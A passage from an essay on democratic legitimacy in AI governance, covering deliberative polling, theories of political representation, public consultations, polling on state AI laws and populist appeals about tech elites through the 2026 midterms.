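This argument works only if the members resemble the public. If the 500 had started at 50% instead of 70%, most of the gap would have existed before anyone spoke, and discussion would have moved them only 5 points. The size of the group also matters. With perfect random sampling, a result of 45% among 500 people has a margin of error of about 4 points, so most of an equally well-informed public would probably oppose the pause. With 200 people the margin is 7 points, so the true figure could be 52%, and with 40 people it is about 15 points. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial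 intelligence* (2026) describes a Swiss assembly of 40 people that wrote 20 proposals, which is a better use of a group that small than estimating a percentage.

The jury comparison shows that it's better to decide after hearing the evidence, but not that 500 people who have heard it are entitled to decide for everyone who hasn't.

### Deferring to people who no longer agree

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017) that giving the group this power would be undemocratic, and that the idea's defenders rely on two claims that undermine each other. They say the group mirrors the public, and also that deliberation filters out ignorance and bias. If Congress should follow the group because its opinions are better, then a panel of experts might do better still, and it needn't resemble the public at all. If the reason is instead that the group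 resembles the public, it no longer applies by Sunday evening, when the group disagrees with the public about the pause.

Fishkin could answer that the members changed their opinions without changing their values. Perhaps one member wanted a pause only to prevent accidents, and became convinced that compulsory testing would prevent more. If Ruth, the bakery owner, wants a pause for the same reason, the same argument might convince her. But Ruth doesn't know whether the majority shares her values. The 45% who still wanted a pause had heard the same evidence, and Lafont points out that an outsider has no more reason to identify with the majority than with the minority.

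The arithmetic helps Lafont here. Ruth is one of the 70% who want a pause. If no opponents switched sides, 45 of every 70 supporters, or 64%, still supported the pause on Sunday. Even if 9 of every 30 opponents became supporters, 36 of every 70 original supporters, or 51%, kept their view. So an informed public could reject the pause even though most people who now want one would still want it. In Japan, by contrast, at most 29 of every 69 supporters kept their view, so a typical supporter there had good reason to think she would have changed her mind.

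Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, objects to *blind* deference, which she defines as deferring to others without reason to expect them to decide as you would have with the relevant information. Someone who knows little about a subject can still defer without doing so blindly. Ruth may know nothing about antitrust law and still sensibly follow a small-business group whose aims she shares. The political theorist Robert Goodin suggested that a person could also choose to follow the majority because she thinks it is usually right. Lafont replies that this may be wise but isn't self-government, because the person would be agreeing to obey decisions whether or not they fit her values.

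Lafont also thinks that people who impose a law on others owe them reasons they could accept. Persuading 500 people doesn't give the rest of the public those reasons, and it leaves them as easy to anger as before. The philosopher Philip Pettit had proposed that a commission including ordinary citizens oversee criminal sentencing, so that politicians couldn't exploit public anger after a horrific crime. Lafont answers that Europeans are safe from a return of the death penalty because an overwhelming majority of them have come to reject it. If Congress dropped the pause on the group's advice and a serious AI accident followed, most of the public would still want a pause and would never have heard the case against it.

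Lafont's objection doesn't rule out representative government, even though elected legislatures also make decisions that most people haven't thought about. Voters can choose a senator who shares their aims and vote against one who doesn't, but they can't vote out a group of 500 strangers that has already disbanded.

### Advice without power

Lafont wants mini-publics to inform public debate rather than settle it. When a mini-public disagrees with the majority of the public, she would let the minority use the result to challenge the majority's view. Opponents of a pause, for example, could report that most participants came to agree with them after hearing both sides, which is more persuasive than insisting that they are right. Supporters would then have good reason to reconsider the arguments, but they would not be obliged to change their position.

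Fishkin worries that deliberating groups without power produce only talk. Lafont replies that newspapers improve public debate without making laws, and that organized campaigns would put a group's findings to use. She would also accept giving these groups some formal power, as long as it helps citizens rather than bypassing them. For example, citizens could propose a law, a deliberating group could examine it, and parliament would have to consider it if the group approved.

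Ireland has used citizens' assemblies to advise on constitutional changes and referendums to decide on them. In 2017 an assembly recommended changing the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, and the next year 66% of voters chose to remove the ban. In 2024, 68% of voters rejected an amendment on family and 74% rejected one on care. Both amendments were based on a later assembly's recommendations, though the government had changed the wording. If that assembly's recommendations had been binding, Ireland might have changed its constitution against the wishes of a large majority.

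But a referendum doesn't ensure that voters have considered the arguments. Lafont imagines a recommendation that would have won 65% of the vote on its merits but wins 80% because voters with no opinion follow the assembly. The result would exaggerate how many people the arguments had persuaded.

### Letting everyone deliberate

Fishkin accepts that leaving most people out is a loss. He describes a *trilemma* among counting people equally, getting them to think carefully, and having them take part in large numbers. A mini-public achieves the first two. A referendum lets everyone take part and counts them equally, but few voters study the question. Public meetings can combine careful thought with wide participation, but the people who turn up are rarely typical of the public.

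In 2004, Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a solution called Deliberation Day. The government would declare a national holiday a few weeks before an election and pay citizens to attend local gatherings of about 500 people, run like deliberative polls. Lafont thinks this could be highly desirable, so she and Fishkin disagree mainly about what to do until it happens.

If 150 million Americans took part, they would need 300,000 gatherings. Holding them online, with software to run the small groups, would cut the cost. In a 2021 trial, 962 people discussed climate policy in 104 such groups. But a day on AI would run short of experts. Two at each gathering would require 600,000, while Grace's survey of AI researchers had 2,778 respondents. The organizers could broadcast a few debates to everyone, but most groups would then get no answers to their own questions.

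Hélène Landemore doubts there is time for such a slow process. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she proposes starting by having chatbots, which about a billion people already use, ask their users what AI should do and what it should never do. People would then correct the resulting draft in online discussions and national assemblies. She admits that chatbot users may not be representative, and that the models' own values are often more extreme than people's.

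AI summaries can also lose minority views. Micah Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan, of which 200 concern its effect on one immigrant neighborhood. A summary might fold those 200 into a vague category or drop them. The views of people who would lose their jobs to AI, or who are waiting for a cure, could disappear from a global consultation in the same way.

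### What Congress could infer

On Fishkin's theory, Congress may infer from the 45% that an informed public would narrowly reject the pause, and it should give that figure more weight than the 70%. On Lafont's theory, Congress may infer only that the case against a pause deserves to be heard by many more people. It could publish the arguments, hold hearings and ask the public again. If support then fell to 50%, the arguments would have persuaded people. If it stayed at 70%, Congress could still vote against the pause, but it couldn't claim that the public agreed with that vote.

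Lafont's course would favor opponents of the pause while the country debated it, because companies would go on building AI. A short restriction that expired unless Congress renewed it would divide the advantage more evenly between the two sides.

Either way, Congress should find out what the people who stopped supporting the pause wanted instead. Suppose the group ended up with 45% for a pause, 35% for compulsory testing and 20% for no new rules. Then 80% wanted either a pause or compulsory testing, and a lobbyist who reported only that the pause had lost would be hiding the main result. Congress should also ask why people changed their minds. If they did so because an expert convinced them that China would never join a pause, their conclusion depends on whether he was right.

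Now suppose the group ends at 72%, close to the public. The two theories then agree, and Congress has much better evidence for a pause than the poll alone gives. Lafont thinks mini-publics may be most valuable when they agree with the public and existing policy doesn't, because officials can no longer say that people hold their view only out of ignorance. Her example is background checks for gun buyers, which 85% of Americans supported and Congress failed to pass. In the notation used earlier, such a result raises *w*, the weight of public opinion, and leaves *r*, the other reasons, unchanged. Congress could still refuse a pause on grounds of national security, but it would have to defend those grounds on their merits.

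### Accepting an unwelcome result

People who dismiss polls because respondents are uninformed should be more willing to accept what people say once they are informed. The closest existing test of this is the Maryland survey, in which 79% favored government testing after reading five arguments against it. None of the critics discussed so far appears to have softened their position because of it. They could fairly object that the respondents never discussed the arguments and that the proposal didn't concern frontier AI, but they should then also say what kind of study would change their minds.

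Advocates of regulation face the same test. Austin calls the Trump administration's position undemocratic, citing a Quinnipiac poll in which 86% supported independent safety standards. If a fair deliberation ended with 45% for a pause, campaigners who had quoted the 70% figure would have to explain why the less informed result was the better guide to the public's will. They could reply, correctly, that 500 ordinary people are no authority on how dangerous AI is, but that objection would apply equally if the group had ended at 72%.

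Even supporters of deliberation can assume they know how it will turn out. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, by Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang (2026), argues that companies and countries would slow down if each could trust the others to do the same, and its subheading claims that a citizens' assembly could slow the development of dangerously powerful AI. An assembly could do this only if its members wanted to, and the 500 in this example did not want a pause.

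Anyone who dislikes a deliberating group's result can find a fault in its method afterward. Both sides could make this less tempting by agreeing beforehand on the sample, the briefing and the question, and by writing down which results they would accept.

### Promises to act

No AI company or national government appears to have promised in advance to follow a mini-public's verdict on AI. Companies have asked for advice but kept the decision. In 2023 Anthropic collected principles from about 1,000 Americans, who proposed and voted on them online, and trained a test model on the results. Landemore reports that the model was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own principles. But a small internal team wrote the new set of principles that Anthropic published for its models in January 2026, with input from the model and some outside experts. OpenAI funded 10 teams in 2023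 to develop ways of consulting the public, and Landemore, who advised the program, says it fell far short of what the company's reach could support. Meta has repeatedly held forums with Stanford, but she describes them as one-off pilots.

Governments have not yet acted on most proposals for citizens' assemblies on AI. An Irish parliamentary committee included one among the 85 recommendations in its first report on AI, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*. The committee repeated the recommendation in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends that the British government establish a permanent assembly.

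Taiwan has come closer to acting on such a result. In March 2024 its digital ministry, which Tang then led, invited people by text message to an online deliberation, where about 450 of them discussed AI and online deception, including scam advertisements. A law passed that July requires platforms to identify their advertisers. The government had other reasons to fight fraud, so it's hard to tell how much the deliberation contributed to the law.

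A government may not keep even an explicit promise to act on a deliberating group's proposals. President Macron told the 150 members of France's climate convention that he would send their proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or straight into regulation. He immediately rejected three of the 149 proposals, and the government weakened or dropped many others. The members later rated the government's treatment of their work at about 3 out of 10.

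A government that doesn't want to hand over its decisions could instead promise to answer each proposal in public by a fixed date and give reasons for any it rejects. It could also consult an assembly before a crisis. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that members could set limits on what officials may do in an emergency, when there would be no time to ask anyone.

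## What elected representatives owe to constituents who know little

When legislators vote on AI, they will have polls, their own reading of the bill, and the arguments of whoever lobbies them. Few will also have a verdict from a citizens' assembly.

Suppose Ruth's senator has to vote on a bill that would make AI companies pass independent safety tests. In her state, 80% of voters support the bill and 10% oppose it, but only 5% rank AI among their top two issues. The senator has spent a month on the bill. She worries about AI as much as her voters do, but she thinks the tests are too crude to catch a dangerous model, so she is inclined to vote no.

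If the representative cares only about re-election, 80% support may not help the bill at all. Of every 100,000 voters, 80,000 support it and 10,000 oppose it. If 1% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents would switch their vote over it, she loses 800 votes by opposing the bill and 1,000 by supporting it. Because supporters outnumber opponents 8 to 1, supporting the bill loses her more votes whenever opponents are more than 8 times as likely to switch. That could easily happen if the opponents include people whose jobs depend on an AI company. The calculation also leaves out whatever the company spends on the campaign. Theories of representation differ on whether she may oppose the bill for this reason.

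### Instructions and judgment

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* distinguishes a *delegate*, who does what her constituents say they want, from a *trustee*, who does what she thinks best. A delegate would vote for the testing bill, though the poll wouldn't help her decide on amendments. Her constituents' instructions still apply if they care little about the issue, but she might be able to trade her vote. If a colleague offered to support cheaper housing in return for a no vote on AI testing, voters who put the cost of living far above AI might want her to accept.

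The classic defense of the representative as a trustee is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, given in 1774 when he had just won a seat in Parliament. Bristol's other new member had told voters that he would obey their instructions, and Burke refused to do the same. He said that constituents' wishes should have "great weight" with a member, who should always put their interests before his own, but that he would betray them if he sacrificed his judgment to their opinion. He argued that laws require debate, and that instructions would let voters perhaps 300 miles away settle a question before anyone had discussed it. He also thought a member should serve the whole nation rather than one city.

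Distance matters less now because Ruth can watch a Senate hearing on her phone. But she probably won't, and a pollster may ask for her opinion before the committee has heard any witnesses. Burke would let the senator vote no because she thinks the tests don't work, but not to please a company that funds her campaign.

Burke also conceded that if government were "a matter of will", the voters' will should prevail over their representative's, but he thought it was a matter of reason. A senator who follows Burke therefore has a good case for overruling Ruth on whether the tests work, but a weak one for overruling her on how cautious to be, because that is closer to a matter of will.

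Representatives can act as trustees more easily on issues that voters pay little attention to. Burke went against Bristol's wishes so often that he had no hope of winning there in 1780, so he withdrew and took a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham. Ruth's senator runs little risk of losing her seat over AI, so she is free to use her own judgment, even if that judgment is bad or she has simply adopted a lobbyist's opinions.

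### Owing an explanation

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin argued that both sides of this debate were partly right. She imagined attending a financial conference on behalf of a man called Jones, who is bad with numbers. If she did what Jones would do there, she would give up and make the wrong decision, which is not what he sent her to do. But she also wouldn't be representing him if she ignored his wishes. Pitkin concluded that representing people means "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them".

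A representative may depart from her constituents' wishes, but she needs a reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pitkin ultimately recommended that people judge representatives by the reasons they give for going against those wishes.

Ruth's senator could tell her that the tests would miss the systems she is afraid of, and that companies would then advertise having passed them. Even if mistaken, that is the right kind of reason because it concerns what Ruth wants protection from. "You couldn't name a single AI law" may be true, but it gives her no reason to think she is better off without the bill.

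The senator also has to listen to her constituents' reply. In *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, Fossen reads Pitkin as saying that neither representatives nor the people they represent have the last word on what those people's interests are. On his reading, a politician who claims to put her constituents first but shuts out their criticism isn't really representing them.

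Pitkin never settled how to identify people's interests, and a clever senator could describe almost any vote as good for Ruth. A public explanation at least gives the senator's critics something to check. If she says the tests are too crude, they can ask what she has done to get better ones.

The senator has this duty even though Ruth isn't interested in AI. Pitkin wrote that a representative need not literally act on people's wishes, but that the wishes must be "potentially there and potentially relevant". Representatives usually explain themselves to whoever asks. When a bill gets little public attention, the people asking will mostly be lobbyists, so the senator would have to volunteer her reasons to everyone else. This seems the most sensible rule for AI, since it gives Ruth's opinion some force without assuming that Ruth has read the bill.

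### What voters will think later

Jane Mansbridge, another political theorist, argued in 2003 that politicians do much more than make promises and then keep or break them, as the usual picture of representation has it. In *anticipatory* representation, a politician acts on latent opinion, trying to do what voters will approve of at the next election. A senator with five years left in her term therefore has to guess how much voters will care about AI by then, and the fact that it ranks low among their concerns today is a poor reason to ignore the poll.

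She also has five years to change their minds. If her allies spend that time running ads claiming that safety tests send jobs to China, voters may well approve of her no vote by the time they judge it. Mansbridge therefore thinks we should judge this kind of representation mostly by the quality of discussion between politicians and voters, not just by how many voters end up satisfied.

Mansbridge also described *gyroscopic* representation, in which politicians act on their own principles and experience, and voters pick someone whose principles they share. This should suit people who know little about policy. Ruth doesn't need to follow an AI bill if she has elected someone who already believes companies shouldn't inspect their own products.

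But general principles can be a poor guide to what people want done about AI. *National AI Toplines* (2025), from the progressive campaign group Demand Progress, reports a survey of 2,257 likely voters. Among Republicans, 61% worried more that government would regulate business too much than too little, but 62% worried more that it would regulate AI too little. At least 23% must have given both answers. A Republican senator who relied on her party's usual view of regulation would misjudge these voters, and they might not find out until after they had elected her.

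Legislators sometimes also speak for people outside their districts, which Mansbridge calls *surrogate* representation. An AI accident could harm people in several states, so Ruth's senator might reasonably feel responsible to people who can't vote for her. An investor who funds campaigns outside his state is also looking for a surrogate, and he can offer a legislator much more than Ruth can.

### Representatives who help form opinions

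Lisa Disch, a political scientist who has also served on the Ann Arbor City Council, thinks representatives help to create the constituencies they speak for by mobilizing citizens around an issue. She thinks it is a mistake to picture voters with finished opinions waiting for someone to act on them. Disch (2011) describes a dilemma for scholars who expect governments to respond to what people want, but find that what people want depends heavily on context. She faults the expectation rather than the people. In Democracy Paradox's *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership* (2022), she says that people want both control over their representatives and creativity from them, and that the two conflict.

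In the Demand Progress survey, for example, Democrats were asked about a bill in Congress to stop states from making their own AI laws, and 30% said states should not be allowed to make them. After they were told that the bill came mainly from President Trump and some Republicans, only 15% wanted Democratic leaders to support it. The two questions differ, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of Trump's name exactly, but it would be surprising if his name had no effect.

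If Disch is right, a senator who quotes a poll on AI is helping to shape the results of the next one. On this view, low salience means that hardly anyone has organized the public on the issue yet, and that somebody will. The senator could do so by holding hearings in her own state where engineers criticize and defend the safety tests, or an AI company could do so with commercials.

Disch would prefer the hearings, because she judges a political system by its *reflexivity*, roughly how far it invites people's objections and takes them into account. Fossen objects that she can't explain why this makes the system more representative. If people's interests have no priority over what politicians make of them, lulling Ruth into agreement should be as good as helping her object. He suggests that representatives can shape people's opinions and still owe them a justification in terms of their interests.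 With that change, Disch's theory is close to Pitkin's and adds the useful warning that a senator can't treat the 80% as something she had no part in shaping.

### Voters who only choose leaders

Walter Lippmann, the skeptic whom Dewey opposed, expected much less of the public. In *The phantom public*, Lippmann (1925) argued that a public able to direct the course of events was a phantom, and that the people directly responsible for a problem should work out the solution. He thought everyone else should ask only whether a rule is defective and who can mend it, and that if a crisis drags on, they can replace the politicians in power with those who are out.

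Even under this theory, the AI polls matter, because one of Lippmann's tests of a rule is whether people assent to it. If 80% of the state wants compulsory testing, most people evidently don't accept letting companies check themselves. The senator should take that as a sign that the rule is defective and have someone look for a better one, though she couldn't learn from the poll whether this bill was that better rule. Lippmann also wanted open debate, so that outsiders could spot people arguing for their own advantage. The senator therefore couldn't justify settling the matter privately with the companies because the issue is a low priority for voters.

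The economist Joseph Schumpeter was harsher. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), he defined democracy as a system in which politicians compete for votes and the winners govern. He wanted voters to leave the winners alone between elections, and he disapproved even of bombarding them with letters. He thought politicians and other persuaders manufacture much of what passes for the popular will. A senator who accepts all this would treat a poll only as a forecast of the next election, and she could ignore polls on AI if only 1 voter in 20 cares much about the issue.

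Schumpeter advised voters to leave their representatives alone between elections, but companies lobby throughout those years. If voters follow his advice, the senator will hear only from the companies. Schumpeter's followers can answer that a rival will take up any popular cause she neglects. A rival has little reason to take up AI while it ranks so low among voters' priorities, though that could change as voters come to care more about it.

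### Asking the public for comments

Governments that want to hear from citizens between elections often invite written comments. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, studied three such consultations. The American one was about AI models that anyone can download, the Colombian one about a plan for adopting AI ethically, and the Australian one about responsible AI in general. Aaronson and Moreno grouped the people and organizations that responded by how they described themselves. They also looked at how widely each government advertised its consultation, what background material it provided, and whether it could show that it had used the comments.

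| Country | Time allowed | Responses | Largest group | What the government published afterward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 5 weeks | 326 | Individuals (74%) | A report that mentioned the comments but didn't show what effect they had |
| Colombia | 9 days | 73 | Academics (58%) | A final plan, six days later, with much the same content as the draft |
| Australia | 2 months | 510 | Individuals (36% of public submissions) | A response that linked people's concerns to planned measures |

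About one American in a million replied to the U.S. notice, which had nine main questions with 52 sub-questions. Most respondents answered only a few of them. In Colombia, the ministry didn't attach the draft plan to its call for comments, and at least one respondent had trouble finding it.

Aaronson and Moreno then placed each government on a scale that runs from informing the public to letting it decide. All three had informed people, consulted them and acknowledged their comments, but none counted as "responsive", because none had really changed its policies as a result. Australia came closest by answering particular submissions, including one from an anonymous individual, and explaining how the comments had led it to set up a temporary group of experts.

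Judging officials by whether they changed the policy suits delegates better than trustees. An official might read a comment carefully, decide that it is wrong, and rightly change nothing. Pitkin would ask whether the official gave reasons, and by that standard Australia did fairly well. The American and Colombian governments still did badly. The American official in charge said his agency had "listened to concerns" but didn't say what they were. Colombia's ministry told the researchers that it had analyzed the comments and added relevant contributions to the plan, but the plan didn't identify any changes.

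Ignoring 326 volunteers isn't the same as ignoring the public, either. Aaronson and Moreno think that people who answer these calls tend to be policy insiders. The figures support this for Colombia but are less clear for the United States, where a third of the individual commenters were anonymous. In Australia, companies and trade associations sent 30% of the public submissions, twice as many as nonprofits. Consultations favor people who care enough about the outcome, or stand to earn enough from it, to write in. Ruth might give a pollster ten minutes, but she won't answer 52 sub-questions after a day at the bakery. If her senator dismisses polls because respondents know little and relies on written comments instead, the senator will hear from better-informed people, many of whom want something from the senator.

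### Polls in the fight over state AI laws

In May 2025 the House narrowly passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. While the Senate was considering the bill, Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, released a poll of 1,022 voters that it had run with the firm Echelon Insights. The group had already led 77 organizations in asking Congress to drop the ban. Its *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) quotes its founder, James Steyer, telling the Senate to remove the ban partly because "the American people hate it".

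The best evidence that voters "hate" the ban was that 59% opposed putting it in the budget bill. Republicans opposed it too, by 50% to 31%. The 59% is a clear majority, though "hate" is a strong word for it. A larger share, 81%, agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". That is a slogan against the ban, and at least 22% of voters agreed with it without saying that they opposed the ban itself. Another question included a reason to oppose the ban, that it could weaken protections for children, and 70% took that side. A senator should have set aside the 81% and 70% results and paid some attention to the 59%.

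On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The poll may have helped, but 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also objected to the ban, and senators had plenty of reason to listen to them. Nobody can tell from the vote how much the poll contributed.

Supporters of the ban tried again that November, this time through the annual defense bill. In the Demand Progress survey about that attempt, 52% of respondents would let states make their own AI laws and 35% would not. Asked about a member of Congress who voted to block state laws, 46% said they would be less likely to vote for that member and 30% said more likely. These answers are weak evidence of a threat to a legislator's seat. They follow the earlier split so closely that people were probably just repeating their opinion of the policy, and few voters ranked AI among their top issues.

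The survey's most useful questions offered a more realistic alternative to state laws. Asked to choose between a single national standard and a national minimum that states could add to, 53% chose the minimum and 34% the single standard. Republicans preferred the single standard by 46% to 38%. But when the next question described a federal standard and asked whether states should still be able to go further, they said yes by 44% to 40%. A senator whose voters are mostly Republicans couldn't honestly cite the Demand Progress survey for either position, so she would have to use her own judgment and explain it.

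The defense bill passed without the ban, and in December President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A legislator who opposed the ban could fairly have told colleagues that most voters didn't want to block state AI laws for ten years with nothing in their place. She would have been wrong to add that voters wanted the states in charge, since far more of Annenberg's respondents preferred the federal government.

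## Appeals to the people against technology elites

Some politicians who want to regulate AI argue from their duty to their constituents, but many say that the people should decide the future of AI, not a few billionaires. Opponents can dismiss this argument as populism. The charge matters because populists treat the public as more united than any poll could show.

### What makes an appeal populist

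In 2004 the political scientist Cas Mudde defined populism as the belief that society is divided into two uniform and hostile groups, "the pure people" and "the corrupt elite", and that politics should express the people's general will. Because this belief doesn't determine policy on taxes or schools, both socialists and nationalists can adopt it. Mudde contrasts populism with pluralism, the view that society consists of many groups with different interests that have to compromise.

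Jan-Werner Müller, a political theorist at Princeton, defines populism more strictly in *What Is Populism?* (2016). Criticizing elites isn't enough, because every opposition party criticizes the people in power. Populists must also claim that they alone represent the people, which excludes anyone who disagrees from the people. When Nigel Farage called the British vote to leave the European Union a victory for "real people", he implied that the 48% who had voted to stay were not part of the people. Losing a vote doesn't refute such a claim, because a populist can always say that a silent majority supports him or that the elite corrupted the result.

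Suppose Ruth, the bakery owner, complains that five executives are deciding how much danger she has to live with, and that she can't vote any of them out. Her complaint doesn't depend on the executives being dishonest or on everyone in town agreeing with her. Her neighbor Carl, an electrician who wires data centers, wants the AI companies left alone. If Ruth thinks Carl should have the same say as she does, her complaint is an ordinary democratic one. It becomes populist if she says that the companies have bought him and that real townspeople all think as she does. "The people should decide" could express either complaint, so it helps to look at how a speaker treats those who disagree.

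### Critics of the companies

Alex Bores co-wrote New York's frontier AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in September he launched Who Decides, a nonprofit that had raised $10 million and planned to work through existing groups in 11 battleground states. It also commissioned a poll of 1,502 registered voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. Half said AI was moving too fast, but AI came last of 13 issues they cared about.

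Few people would pick billionaires over the public. But the public can't write safety rules itself, so somebody still has to choose whether Congress, the states or a new agency will write them. The result is good evidence that voters don't want the companies in charge, but it doesn't show who they want instead.

Bores mostly makes the ordinary complaint. In The Up and Up's account, he thinks the dispute over his law is about whether accountable officials or a self-interested industry should set the rules. He comes closer to populism when he describes his opponents. He told Gioino that those who fought the law were always "a small subset of Silicon Valley", and that 80% of Americans want more regulation. Gioino compares this with Annenberg's finding that 65% think the government has done too little. The 15-point difference is about one American in seven, and most of these people don't work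 in Silicon Valley. The Up and Up also cites a finding that 80% would maintain safety and data security rules even if AI developed more slowly. If Bores had that figure in mind, he mistook support for keeping rules for a demand for more of them.

AI industry money was also on both sides of the primary, so it wasn't simply the people against the industry. In June, The Nation's *Alex Bores* (2026) introduced an article in which Bores complained that tech billionaires were funding a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited money on elections independently of the candidates, to defeat him. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants light regulation, did spend more than $8.1 million against him. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave the network $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). But Public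 First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting Bores, so nearly two thirds of the two networks' spending on the race was on his side. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

The campaign group Climate Power published a survey with a less loaded question. In Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), 69% of 5,008 respondents agreed that decisions about AI "should not be left alone to a small group of private tech companies", while 17% disagreed and 14% were not sure. Harris voters (72%) and Trump voters (68%) agreed at similar rates. The statement is close to a pure example of the ordinary complaint, since it doesn't accuse anyone of corruption or claim that the people are united. However, its agree-or-disagree format tends to inflate agreement.

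Respondents in the same research also had to pick whom they trusted more to protect communities from the effects of data centers. They picked government agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency 72% of the time and Big Tech companies 26% of the time. These answers don't fit a revolt against elites in general, because people who distrust the companies seem quite willing to rely on unelected civil servants.

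In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on building data centers, to "give democracy a chance to catch up" and to make technology benefit everyone and not just the richest 1%. The contrast with the 1% is populist, but he was asking for time for elected officials to decide, and they might let construction resume. Gina Hinojosa, who won the Texas governorship in November, campaigned for a similar moratorium until the legislature could meet to pass restrictions, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

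A national moratorium would also stop construction in towns that want it. In the Blue Rose research, 52% of respondents opposed building data centers close to where people live. But 53% would support one near their own community if it ran mainly on clean energy such as wind or solar, and 28% would oppose it. A senator who claimed that the people want no more data centers would be leaving out that, for many of them, support depends on the energy source.

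Sanders has also proposed a bill with Representative Greg Casar that would pause AI development itself and ban superintelligence. A large majority of voters support the bill, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). But when the AI Policy Institute asked respondents to choose between a temporary ban on more powerful systems and mandatory standards, 66% chose the standards.

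Republican critics of the companies vary in the same way. In September 2025 Senator Josh Hawley told a conservative conference that Americanism and the "transhumanist revolution" could not coexist, which suggests that people who welcome the technology are not fully American. That month he and a Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, also introduced a bill requiring developers to submit advanced AI systems for government testing. People can support that bill without deciding who counts as a true American. Steve Bannon, who calls himself a populist, comes closer to Müller's definition. He warns that technology oligarchs want a new feudalism with everyone else as serfs, and he presents his movement as the defender of ordinary Americans.

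An attack on an elite can also be accurate. Ruddock quotes Matthew Rodriguez, a Texas organizer, as saying that the "same people" who close schools for lack of money give billions to data centers. The state funds schools, and its tax exemption for data centers is projected to cost $3.3 billion. Rodriguez is describing a choice officials made, and voters can judge it without believing that all Texans want the same thing.

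### The same appeal against regulation

Opponents of regulation also claim to defend the people against an elite. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen listed among his enemies credentialed experts, whom he described as "unelected, and unaccountable" and as playing God with other people's lives. During the New York primary, Josh Vlasto, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said that Anthropic, its investors and the effective altruists had bought Bores, and that anyone who thought backing him meant taking on billionaires was fooling themselves. David Sacks's phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" and President Trump's word "hoax" similarly imply that a small group is deceiving the public for its own ends.

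This is partly a fair democratic complaint. Nobody elected Anthropic's executives or the donors who fund safety research, and the public is entitled to know when they pay for a campaign. But the complaint gives no reason to prefer Andreessen's side, since he wasn't elected either.

The claim that the public has been deceived about AI becomes populist when those making it say they know that the real public supports the industry, whatever people tell pollsters. They can then treat any unfavorable poll as proof of the deception, even one like the Maryland survey, whose respondents had read both sides' arguments.

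### What political messages do to voters

Anti-elite appeals might still be useful if they got people to act on an issue they rank near the bottom of their priorities. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested how political messages about AI and automation affect voters. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read a statement by a fictional politician, and a control group read nothing.

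The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote the technology. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement combined the two. All participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three online petitions, each matching one of the statements.

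| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | 2.6 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Balanced | 4 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
| Pessimistic | 6.7 points higher | No significant change |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI changes which policies people want but reduces their political engagement. They think this helps explain why politicians hesitate to campaign on AI. But only the optimistic and balanced statements made people less willing to sign. The pessimistic statement, the closest to what campaigners for regulation say, made more people want intervention and had no clear effect on their willingness to act.

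None of the effects on policy preferences lasted until the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later. Willingness to sign is also a weak measure of engagement, because only about 3% of the sample went on to sign a petition. The statements were about jobs and growth, and participants read them when few politicians were campaigning on AI, so an attack on technology billionaires might have had different effects in 2026.

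In Blue Rose's message tests, a message promising human oversight of decisions about health care, jobs and legal rights raised support for a candidate by 1.9 points, while one attacking "Trump and Big Tech Billionaires" over data centers raised it by 0.6. The two messages were about different subjects, so the attack on billionaires may not explain the whole gap. Still, although 64% of Americans told the same firm that the country is rigged for the elite, the message attacking billionaires evidently didn't win many of them over.

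### The November elections

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits opposition to data centers with helping to shape key races. Voters in 10 states backed local restrictions on data centers, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). The side opposing development won 40 of 41 local contests. Places where the issue reached the ballot may have been unusually hostile to data centers, but *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) also found big majorities of voters against a data center in their own community.

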